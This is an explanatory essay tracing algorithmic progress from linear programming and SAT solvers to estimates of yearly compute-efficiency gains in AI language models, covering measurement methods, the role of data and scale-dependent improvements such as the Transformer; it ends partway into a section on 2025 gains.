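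Between 1988 and 2004, linear programming algorithms became about 3,300 times as fast, while the machines running them became about 1,600 times as fast, according to *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012). The algorithms' gain amounts to a doubling in speed every 16 months. Specialists in the 1980s had not expected this. After nearly forty years of work, they thought that linear programming had matured and that only faster machines would bring further gains. The algorithms improved partly because a new method that Narendra Karmarkar published in 1984 revived research. Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind two leading solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, saw essentially no improvement in the standard methods after 2004, and slides from Gurobi Optimization (2017) still reported little progress.

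For about thirty years, theorists published ideas for mixed-integer solvers that the commercial programs hardly used. In 1998 the developers of CPLEX added as many of them as they could, and the new version was more than ten times as fast as the previous one. Bixby tested every version from 1991 to 2007 on 1,892 problems and put the total gain at 29,000-fold. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an OpenAI study that also reviews older fields, reports a doubling every 13 months over 21 years.

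These figures depend heavily on how the gains are measured. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports that Lodi compared the same 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX and found only a 68-fold gain. Bixby had compared each version with the one before, using the problems that at least one of the two could solve, and multiplied the results, so his figure of 29,000 combines gains on different sets of problems. Lodi compared the two versions directly, but the 1991 version could solve only 15% of the problems within the time limit. His figure is probably too low, because the unfinished runs would have taken longer than the limit.

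Koch and colleagues then ran their own comparison. For each problem, they took the fastest solver from around 2001 and the fastest from 2020.

| Gain, 2001–2020 | Linear | Mixed-integer |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 9× | 50× |
| Better hardware | 20× | 20× |
| Both | 180× | 1,000× |

A 50-fold gain is about 22% a year, or a doubling every three and a half years, which is much slower than Bixby's rate for the 1990s. Hardware speed also grew more slowly than Moore's law would suggest. Doubling every two years for twenty years multiplies the number of transistors by about 1,000, but the tests used single-core code, and clock rates had stalled.

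The averages cover only problems that both generations could solve. In a standard collection of 240 problems, there were 149 that no old solver could solve even after a day on a modern computer, while the new ones typically took less than two minutes. No single speed-up factor can express this, and Koch and colleagues got gains from 37-fold to 8,125-fold on this collection by changing the time limit and the penalty for unsolved problems.

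Faster machines would not have solved most of those 149 problems. Only 14 problems in the whole study took the old solvers between two hours and a day, so a computer twelve times as fast would have brought only those 14 within a two-hour limit. Koch and colleagues say that typically a new algorithm makes a problem solvable, then algorithms and hardware both speed it up, and once it is easy, only hardware helps. They also report that each new idea now helps a smaller share of problems.

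### Old solvers on new machines

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) directly compared progress in hardware with progress in algorithms. SAT, or Boolean satisfiability, is the problem of determining whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, among other things. Fichte and colleagues ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table counts a problem as solved if at least one of the three solvers solved it.

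| Problems solved, of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers | 124 | 198 |

New solvers on the old machine tied with old solvers on the new machine, though the new solvers averaged slightly more problems per solver (94 against 80). Two decades of progress in either hardware or algorithms added 37 problems to the number solved, while both together added 111. The new solvers gained twice as many problems from the faster machine as the old ones did.

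The individual results are uneven. Grasp, the oldest solver, solved 73 problems on the old machine and only 76 on one twenty years newer. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, solved 77 on the old machine, fewer than the 93 that a 2003 solver managed on the new one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat19's developers tuned it to modern hardware. The researchers chose problems that old solvers and old machines had some chance of solving, and they warn that other collections might give a different result.

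### Why some records look smooth

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, the broadest of the earlier surveys, Grace (2013) collected records for SAT, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation, and machine learning. She found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Chess programs, for example, had gained about 50 Elo rating points a year for four decades, and hardware may explain about half of that. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reviews later work, including the SAT experiment, and also concludes that algorithms have mattered about as much as hardware.

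Grace found mostly small improvements that added up to a fairly smooth curve, whereas Sherry and Thompson found rare jumps. Both can be right because they measured different things. Sherry and Thompson followed one exact problem at a time and counted only changes in how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Grace mostly followed whole programs, which combine many methods and handle many tasks, so one breakthrough moves the average only a little. Smaller improvements that Sherry and Thompson didn't count also fill the gaps between jumps.

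She warned that the fastest-improving fields attract the most attention, which makes algorithms in general seem to improve faster than they do. In SAT competitions, whose organisers chose the problems in advance, solvers improved by only 5 to 15% a year, a doubling every 5 to 14 years. Studies that picked their problems afterwards showed much faster progress. Whether progress seems to speed up or slow down can also depend on the unit. Each time a chess program doubles in speed, it examines twice as many positions but looks ahead only a fixed number of extra moves and gains a roughly fixed number of Elo points.

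In machine learning, Grace found steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, apart from recent progress on some vision tasks. AI Impacts, a research group that reproduces her findings, notes that they stop in 2013 and that machine learning sped up afterwards. Someone who extrapolated her curves would have missed the speedup.

Algorithms and hardware have improved at similar rates, which is odd because different people work on them. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that researchers always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but need fast computers to explore them. If so, algorithms that run one step at a time should have improved more slowly once single processors did, while algorithms that split into parallel parts should have kept improving.

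Judging by the solvers, the pace of algorithm research probably depends partly on hardware. The simplex method, the classic approach to linear programming, is very hard to run in parallel, and it stopped improving at about the same time as clock rates. More recently, developers have written linear programming methods for graphics processors, the highly parallel chips that also train AI models. No leading solver used such chips in 2020, but *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2019), a talk updated in March 2026, lists several that do. The best of them slightly outperforms the best solver on an ordinary processor. However, mixed-integer solvers improved steadily after 2004 without much help from parallel hardware, and the ideas behind the 1998 jump were already decades old when someone put them into a commercial program.

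### Where no ceiling is known

For most practical problems, nobody has proved a lower bound as tight as the one for sorting. Every known SAT algorithm takes exponential time on the hardest cases, but whether a fast one exists is an open question, known as P versus NP. Even a proof that none exists would apply only to the worst cases, and solvers have improved largely by exploiting patterns in the problems people want to solve.

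The limits on learning algorithms are even less well known. A lower bound needs an exact problem and a list of permitted operations, and "answer questions well" includes neither. Theorists can prove bounds for simple versions of learning, such as working out which of N possible rules produced a set of yes-or-no labels. By the same argument as for sorting, k labels distinguish at most 2ᵏ rules, so some rules take at least log₂ N labels to identify. For a million rules, that is only 20 labels. The bound limits how little data a program can learn from, but implies almost nothing about how much computing the program needs.

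Progress can stop even where nobody has proved a limit, as it did in linear programming after 2004. But specialists in the 1980s also thought the field was finished, shortly before its algorithms became 3,300 times as fast.

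## How the rate of AI software progress is measured

Researchers measure AI software progress by estimating how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same test score. They can compare two sorting methods by counting steps because both produce the same sorted list, but two AI models rarely give the same answers. For language models, most published estimates of the yearly reduction in compute range from about 3-fold to 60-fold. The margins of error are so wide that most of these estimates do not contradict one another.

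### The distance between two curves

Suppose a developer trains the same kind of model at several sizes and plots capability on the vertical axis against training compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. The points form a rising curve. The developer then improves the method and repeats the process, which gives a second curve to the left of the first. The horizontal distance between the curves is the compute-efficiency gain. If the old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a score of 60% and the new one needs 2 × 10²³, the gain is a factor of 5. The vertical distance is the gain in capability at the same compute.

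*AI software progress*, a page from the research institute Epoch AI, counts better algorithms, data and training techniques as software progress. The gain is how much less compute new software needs to match the performance of old software, which can be read from curves of each one's performance against compute on a log scale. The gain is a single number only if the two curves are parallel. If the new software's curve is steeper, the gain grows with compute, which most estimates ignore.

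In a February 2026 essay, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, compared two OpenAI models trained with about the same amount of compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. Ho used the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's other GPT models to estimate how much more compute the older methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The estimated gain is 2-fold to 5-fold a year, which compounds over five years to between 32 and about 3,000 times GPT-3's compute.

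The comparison probably has errors in both directions. The other GPT models came out in different years, so their scores rose partly because of better methods. Crediting the whole rise to compute overstates the effect of compute and understates the software gain. But gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it uses more compute per question than GPT-3 did. Some of its higher score may come from that.

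### Following the cheapest model to reach a score

One way to estimate the yearly rate is to pick a score, find the first model that reached it, and list each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a straight line fitted to these models, with the date on one axis and the logarithm of compute on the other, gives the yearly gain. The researcher repeats this for other scores and averages the results.

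*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI, tracked the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. That compute halved every 16 months until 2019, a fall of about 1.7-fold a year.

Aaron Scher applied the method to language models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. He measured capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median across different scores was a 16-fold gain a year, and an average with weights he chose was about 60-fold. He expected a 20-fold gain the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

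The estimates behind these averages vary widely. The line for a score of 45 on the index implied a 30,000-fold gain a year, while the line for a score of 50 implied a 2-fold gain. Each line is based on only two to eight models, and one wrong compute figure can change it greatly because the method always selects the model that appears to have used the least compute. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave a gain of about 200-fold a year, until he corrected the compute estimates for a couple of models.

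*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used the same method to check its main result and found gains from 2-fold to 400-fold a year across ten bands of capability, with a median of about 10-fold. The paper also gives an example of how badly the method can mislead. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If software improved 5-fold every month, the yearly gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold. More likely, two companies with different methods happened to release models in consecutive months.

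A critic of Scher's analysis similarly objected that the high rates came mainly from Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers, many believe, used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Almost any later model looks efficient next to those two, so the critic wanted separate estimates for catching up with them and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. When Scher excluded the two models, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. The critic accepted that they did not drive the result, but still thought the fall in the average was large for dropping two data points. The two ended with fairly close forecasts of how much the compute needed to match a leading DeepSeek model would fall in the year to September 2026. Scher forecast 20-fold and the critic about 13-fold.

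### Fitting a formula to compute and date

The other method fits a formula that relates capability to compute and release date across many models. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) did this for more than a hundred image models from the previous decade and found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or about a 2.5-fold increase a year. The accompanying paper, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, concluded that algorithms had contributed roughly as much as larger compute budgets. *Algorithmic progress in language models* used the same approach on over 200 language models and found a gain of about 3-fold a year between 2012 and 2023.

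Developers used more compute almost every year while their methods also improved, which makes it hard for any such formula to separate the two. Ho and Denain's team tried to get around this by measuring the effect of compute separately. They first put 179 models on one capability scale, using scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

C = k · ln F + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the software. Increasing software quality by Δb cuts the compute needed to reach a given C by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

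To find k, Ho and colleagues looked at families of models that share one training recipe and differ mainly in size, so that software quality is the same within each family. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Next they calculated b for every model by subtracting k · ln F from C. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain is therefore

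e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family has a k of 0.20, which gives a 4-fold gain a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives a 20-fold gain. A low k raises the estimate because compute then adds less capability, so software must account for more of the improvement, and because each unit of software quality replaces more compute. Across the families, the estimates with their margins of error range from 1-fold a year, which means no progress, to 50-fold.

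Estimating k from all the models avoids relying on so few, but it brings back the original problem, because later models had both more compute and better software. When Ho and colleagues did this, k rose to 0.22 and the estimated gain fell to 2.7-fold. According to Ho's essay for Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker also used a statistical approach in 2025 and estimated a gain of about 3-fold a year.

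### Evidence from prices

Software progress also reduces the computing needed to run a finished model, a process called inference. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates this reduction from the prices that companies charged between April 2024 and October 2025. It multiplies each model's price per token (a word or piece of a word) by the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark, because a reasoning model with a low price per token can use so many tokens that its answers are still expensive.

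Among the models with the best scores for their price, the price of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Some of this fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. Repeating the calculation for open-weight models only reduced the effect of competition, because anyone can download and run these models, so sellers cannot charge much more than computing costs. Dividing the result by the fall in hardware prices left a fall of about 3-fold a year.

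Progress was much faster for strong models than for weak ones. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. The data for software engineering were so sparse that the result is compatible with no progress. Testing the newest models did not get cheaper, because they are larger and reason for longer.

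The agreement with the 3-fold estimates for training may be a coincidence, since a model that is cheap to run can be expensive to train. Developers often train a small model on much more data than is efficient for its size, because the extra training costs less than they save by running a smaller model for millions of people.

### Every estimate side by side

After reviewing most of this evidence, Ho gave a best guess of 10-fold a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thought it unlikely that several different approaches would all show rapid progress by coincidence.

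| Estimate | Data | Method | Gain per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image models, 2012–2019 | Fixed score | 1.7× | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image models, decade to 2022 | Formula | 2.5× | – |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023 | Formula | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language models, 2023–2025 | Formula | 6× | 1–50× |
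| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Language models | Formula | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Language models, 2023–2025 | Fixed score | 16–60× | 2–200× (80%, forecast) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Inference prices, 2024–2025 | Formula | 3× | 5–10× before adjustments |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Earlier estimates | Judgement | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

All the central estimates exceed the Moore's law rate of 1.41-fold a year. If hardware and spending together grow 3.75-fold a year, Ho's interval corresponds to doubling times for effective compute between 1.6 and 4.1 months. Over three years, the shortest doubling time gives more than 15,000 times as much growth as the longest.

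### Why the estimates disagree

AI companies often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders must estimate a model's compute or leave the model out. For example, OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level of capability earlier and plausibly with less compute, but Scher had no reliable compute figure for o1. His line for the compute needed to reach that level therefore starts at a higher point, with Grok 3, and falls more steeply than it might have if he had included o1.

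*Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also use the most compute, the formula counts part of the gain from their methods as a gain from compute and understates software progress. If developers with weaker methods use extra compute to compensate, the formula overstates software progress. Ho, who co-wrote the paper, reported that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower and called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". If this means dividing the exponent by nine, 3-fold growth a year becomes 13% a year, well below Moore's law.

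Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, makes software progress look faster. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and needed only 3% of its training compute. Estimates usually count only the small model's compute, although the small model could not exist without the large one. Scher included distilled models because he was measuring how quickly others can catch up with an existing capability, and those developers can learn from existing models. Distillation reduces the compute they need, but it does not help a company train a model better than any that exists. Ho and colleagues excluded the distilled models they knew of. Adding them back changed the central estimate only from 6-fold to about 5-fold, but developers often do not disclose whether they used distillation.

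Companies may also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which raises scores more than general ability. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which major companies publish their scores with those on which they do not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the published ones. Random groupings of benchmarks often produce differences at least as large, so this is weak evidence of targeting. The difference is not negligible, however, because with a k of 0.168 it is equivalent to doubling the training compute.

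### Reasoning models as a single large step

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict very large amounts of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and solve problems. Most estimates mainly reflect pre-training, because companies publish little about the compute they use afterwards. This omission has become more serious since developers began to spend heavily on reasoning models, which they improve by rewarding correct solutions.

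In 2025 Ho and Arden Berg estimated that the early reasoning models improved compute efficiency roughly 10-fold on GPQA and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch AI compares the gain on some benchmarks to that from the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Some of the gain in training is offset by the extra computing needed whenever someone uses the model, so the total gain is smaller than 10-fold and depends on how much people use it.

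A step this large makes the yearly rate depend on the period a researcher chooses. A 10-fold step contributes a factor of 1.6 a year to a five-year average, but the whole factor of 10 to a one-year average. The estimates that begin in 2023 cover a short period that includes the arrival of reasoning models, which is one reason to expect them to be higher than the estimate for 2012–2023. Older fields of computing also had occasional jumps, which a fitted line turns into a steady percentage.

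### Better data or better algorithms

Ho was suspicious of his own figure of 10-fold a year. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient. The two designs are too similar for this to be plausible. The high figure may be due partly to improvements that have larger effects at greater compute, and partly to better training data.

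In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that better training data explains most of the gains credited to algorithms. He pointed out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained on mostly unsorted web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge numbers of mathematics, programming and multiple-choice exercises, many of them generated by other AI models. Millidge expects that Llama 2 would still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for this. He also noted that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each had revenues of around $1 billion. He admitted that this evidence doesn't measure the share of progress that came from data, and proposed measuring it by training old and new designs on both old and new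 data.

Patel and Han ran a small version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026. They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained a model on each of the 49 combinations, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest text collection contained pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the latest was a much larger, carefully filtered part of the web. In training runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data brought a 12-fold gain, and better recipes brought a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

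Patel and Han compared the oldest recipe and data directly with the newest and found a combined efficiency gain of 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15-fold. If the gains from recipes and data were fully independent, together they would make training 44 times as efficient. The gains overlap a good deal when measured in compute, even though their effects on test scores mostly add up. The combined rate is about half the 3-fold estimate for pre-training.

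These training runs used less than a ten-millionth of the compute used to train the largest models in Ho and colleagues' data. Patel and Han think that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from messy text. They also argue that much of the work on model design has gone into making very large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable, and that a small experiment cannot show the value of that work. The choice of test also affects the results. Models trained on one collection with more code, legal opinions and scientific papers did worse than those trained on its predecessor, probably because the benchmarks consist mostly of questions in ordinary English.

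Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had already argued in February 2026 that improvements to the learning algorithm itself were modest. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimated that they had brought less than a 10-fold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer and one correction to the balance between model size and data. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had guessed in 2025 that the total rate was about 4-fold a year. Byrnes suspected that this counted some improvements twice. For example, if a company buys more chips, its utilisation might fall from 60% to 40% before its engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers have made training 1.5 times as efficient, but multiplying this gain by the growth in compute at constant utilisation counts it twice.

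To check his account, Byrnes used nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 for $73. Training GPT-2 had cost about $43,000 seven years earlier, so the cost fell about 600-fold. Byrnes suggested this breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (data) = 600

Byrnes chose the factors to match the total, so the match shows only that his account is possible. Without the hardware factor, the gain is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, which is close to the low end of the published estimates. Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, first estimated the gain from learning algorithms at 3-fold to 5-fold, then raised his estimate after readers listed techniques he had missed.

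One reader questioned the division between data and algorithms. When a program generates the training examples, a better algorithm produces the better data, and the exercises that developers use for reasoning models would be useless without the matching training method. The split also depends on how researchers measure capability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* measured how well models predict standard collections of text, and better training data helps much less with that than with exam-style benchmarks. Data is therefore a better explanation for the high rates that Scher and Ho found on benchmarks than for the older 3-fold estimate.

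How long data can keep contributing to progress depends on its source. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering a fixed archive can bring only limited gains. Developers can also pay experts to write new examples or use AI models to generate them, but Patel and Han did not test how much either adds.

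## Why most measured software gains appear only at large computing scale

Better data is one explanation for the high estimates of software progress. Another is that some new methods, called scale-dependent improvements, save a larger share of the compute as training runs get larger. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, so a single improvement of this kind can look like many years of steady software progress.

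### How one invention can look like steady progress

Most estimates of the yearly rate treat the curves for old and new methods as parallel. Scaling laws show what happens if the curves have different slopes. Suppose the part of the error that training can still remove falls with training compute C as follows:

old method: error = a · C^(−α)

new method: error = b · C^(−β)

Here a and b are constants, and α and β set how steeply the error falls. A developer who spends C on the old method reaches an error of a · C^(−α). If the new method reaches the same error with only C/G, then G is the compute-efficiency gain:

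b · (C/G)^(−β) = a · C^(−α)

G = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β)

If α and β are equal, the exponent of C is zero and G is constant. If β is greater than α, G grows as C grows.

C in this formula is the compute that the old method would need. In terms of K, the compute that a developer actually spends on the new method, the gain is

G = (a/b)^(1/α) · K^(β/α−1)

If K grows exponentially, so does G. When K grows fourfold a year, G grows by a factor of 4^(β/α−1) a year, even if nobody invents anything after the new method.

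Even a small difference in slope makes the gain grow substantially with compute. In the experiments below, α was 0.067 and β was 0.093, so ten times the compute cut the removable error by 14% with the old method and by 19% with the new one. That makes β/α−1 about 0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 2.4, and fourfold annual growth in compute raises the gain by 71% a year.

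### The small changes do not add up

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that algorithms improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind that improvement.

The researchers started from a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million adjustable numbers. They replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

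| Modern component | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal values before each processing step instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the network's numbers, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding, a way to represent the order of words | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a formula applied inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05× |

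The combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. For the changes made to Transformers since 2017, that product is 3.55, but a Transformer with all of them was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with none. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the type of network that preceded Transformers, compared with a product of 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which may run worse than a real Model T because the parts do not fit together. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributes.

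The size of the overlap is uncertain. The combined figures come from curves fitted to many models, and when the researchers compared individual training runs instead, they got 2.7-fold and 5.9-fold. Both methods give gains far too small to explain the 22,000-fold figure. For three changes the researchers did not test, published estimates are about 2-fold for mixture of experts (a design in which only a few parts of the network work on each token), 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9-fold gain gives about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

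### Two changes that grow with compute

The researchers then trained models of many sizes to see whether the gains depended on scale. The older type of network, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer can compare each token directly with all the earlier ones. The LSTMs had up to 20.5 million adjustable numbers and the Transformers up to 29 million.

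As compute increased, the Transformer's error fell more steeply than the LSTM's, with the exponents used above (0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM). At a fairly high error, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. At a lower error, which takes a Transformer about 27 times as much compute to reach, it was 29 times as efficient. Extending the curves to the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives an efficiency gain of about 77-fold.

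A Transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, so later refinements barely changed the slope. This difference would still double the gain between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP, but Gundlach and colleagues treat it as negligible, and it is small compared with the gap between the Transformer and the LSTM.

The second scale-dependent change concerned how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. Based on a scaling law they published in 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into a larger model. With 100 times the compute, a developer following their rule would make the model 29 times as large and use 3.5 times as much data. In 2022, the team behind the Chinchilla model found that both should grow about equally, or roughly tenfold each in this example. The two rules give similar results at around 10²⁰ FLOP and diverge above that, so the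 correction became more valuable as training runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the published formulas, assuming developers had followed the earlier rule, although it is unclear how many did.

They then extended all the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is where the trend for notable models stood in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
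| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Scale-independent changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The total gain is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. It corresponds to 2.1-fold a year, well below Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year for Epoch AI, so scale dependence alone does not explain the highest estimates.

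If the breakdown is roughly right, AI software progressed much as older fields of computing did, with rare jumps and small refinements in between. The record looks smoother because compute grew steadily and the Transformer's advantage grew with it.

### The rate depends on the starting point

Scale dependence also makes it unclear what a yearly rate of software progress measures. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using the same method but more compute each time. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. Its gain over a dense Transformer, in which the whole network processes every token, stays at 2-fold.

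If the developer's compute grows fourfold a year, its effective compute grows about 6.5-fold a year measured against LSTMs and fourfold measured against dense Transformers. Both figures are for the same models. The LSTM figure is higher only because LSTMs would need ever more compute to match those models, and nobody is trying to train LSTMs at that scale. Rapid growth against an old baseline is therefore not evidence that this year's methods are better than last year's.

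The zero depends on the assumption that mixture of experts always doubles efficiency, which newer work disputes. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that the advantage of mixture of experts over dense models grows with compute. It predicted a gain of more than 7-fold at 10²² FLOP for a design with an activation ratio of 3.1%, meaning that only a small part of the network processes each token. Whether adding experts makes the curve steeper may depend on the design. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes theoretical conditions under which adding experts mainly shifts the curve without changing its slope. If the advantage grows with compute, the developer's yearly gain against a dense Transformer is above zero, but it still comes from more compute rather than new ideas.

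### Extrapolating over five orders of magnitude

The weakest part of the argument is that it extrapolates far beyond the experiments. Ho noted that the LSTM runs in an earlier version of the study used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and called it heroic to extrapolate from there over five orders of magnitude. The slopes might change with scale.

The estimated 3,360-fold gain is very sensitive to those slopes. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. When they kept the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, inside the range they had tested, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. When they changed only the exponent in the formula, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.2 million-fold. The second test is harsher than necessary because it also changes the errors already measured in the experiments. In both tests, the two scale-dependent changes accounted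 for most of the progress, so that conclusion is much firmer than the 3,360-fold estimate.

LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and have published very little on how to scale up LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. But Gundlach and colleagues tuned the size of the adjustments separately for each type of network, and their Transformer exponent is close to the 0.092 to 0.106 that an independent study found. Droppo and Elibol also found in 2021 that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do on speech. Other studies have reported that design changes hardly affect the slope, so the question is still open.

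In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguished methods that help at any scale from those that help mainly at large scale. From the translation results in the original Transformer paper, they estimated a 20-fold to 50-fold gain over earlier designs, which is lower than the 77-fold extrapolation but of the same order. They then trained models of two sizes, with about 50 million and 110 million adjustable numbers, and measured the gain from each method. A gain below 1 means the method wasted compute.

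| Method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sanderson and colleagues correctly predicted that the first two methods, which simplify how a Transformer compares tokens, would do better in larger models, although neither reached a gain of 1. The other methods were expected to help equally at every scale, but their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Gains that shrink with scale are as much a problem for the usual estimates as gains that grow.

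These results are weak evidence about any trend, since they cover only two model sizes and training stopped well before the models finished learning. They are also inconsistent, because in the larger model multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower error than the unmodified model, which should mean a gain above 1. The combined gains are close to the products of the individual gains (3.65 and 1.92), unlike those Gundlach and colleagues found, so improvements may overlap less in some combinations than in others.

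Data could fill some of the remaining 6.5-fold gap, but its contribution is hard to add to the total. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and left it out of the 3,360-fold total. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han measured a 12-fold gain from data, which would more than cover the gap. But that gain comes from small runs scored on benchmarks, while the 22,000-fold estimate is based on text prediction. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, cites "A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering", which found that filtering helps at low compute but that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

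### Reinforcement learning and the gains of 2025

Ho also objected that AI capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which would not be expected if software gains came from growing compute. He thought better data was a more likely explanation.

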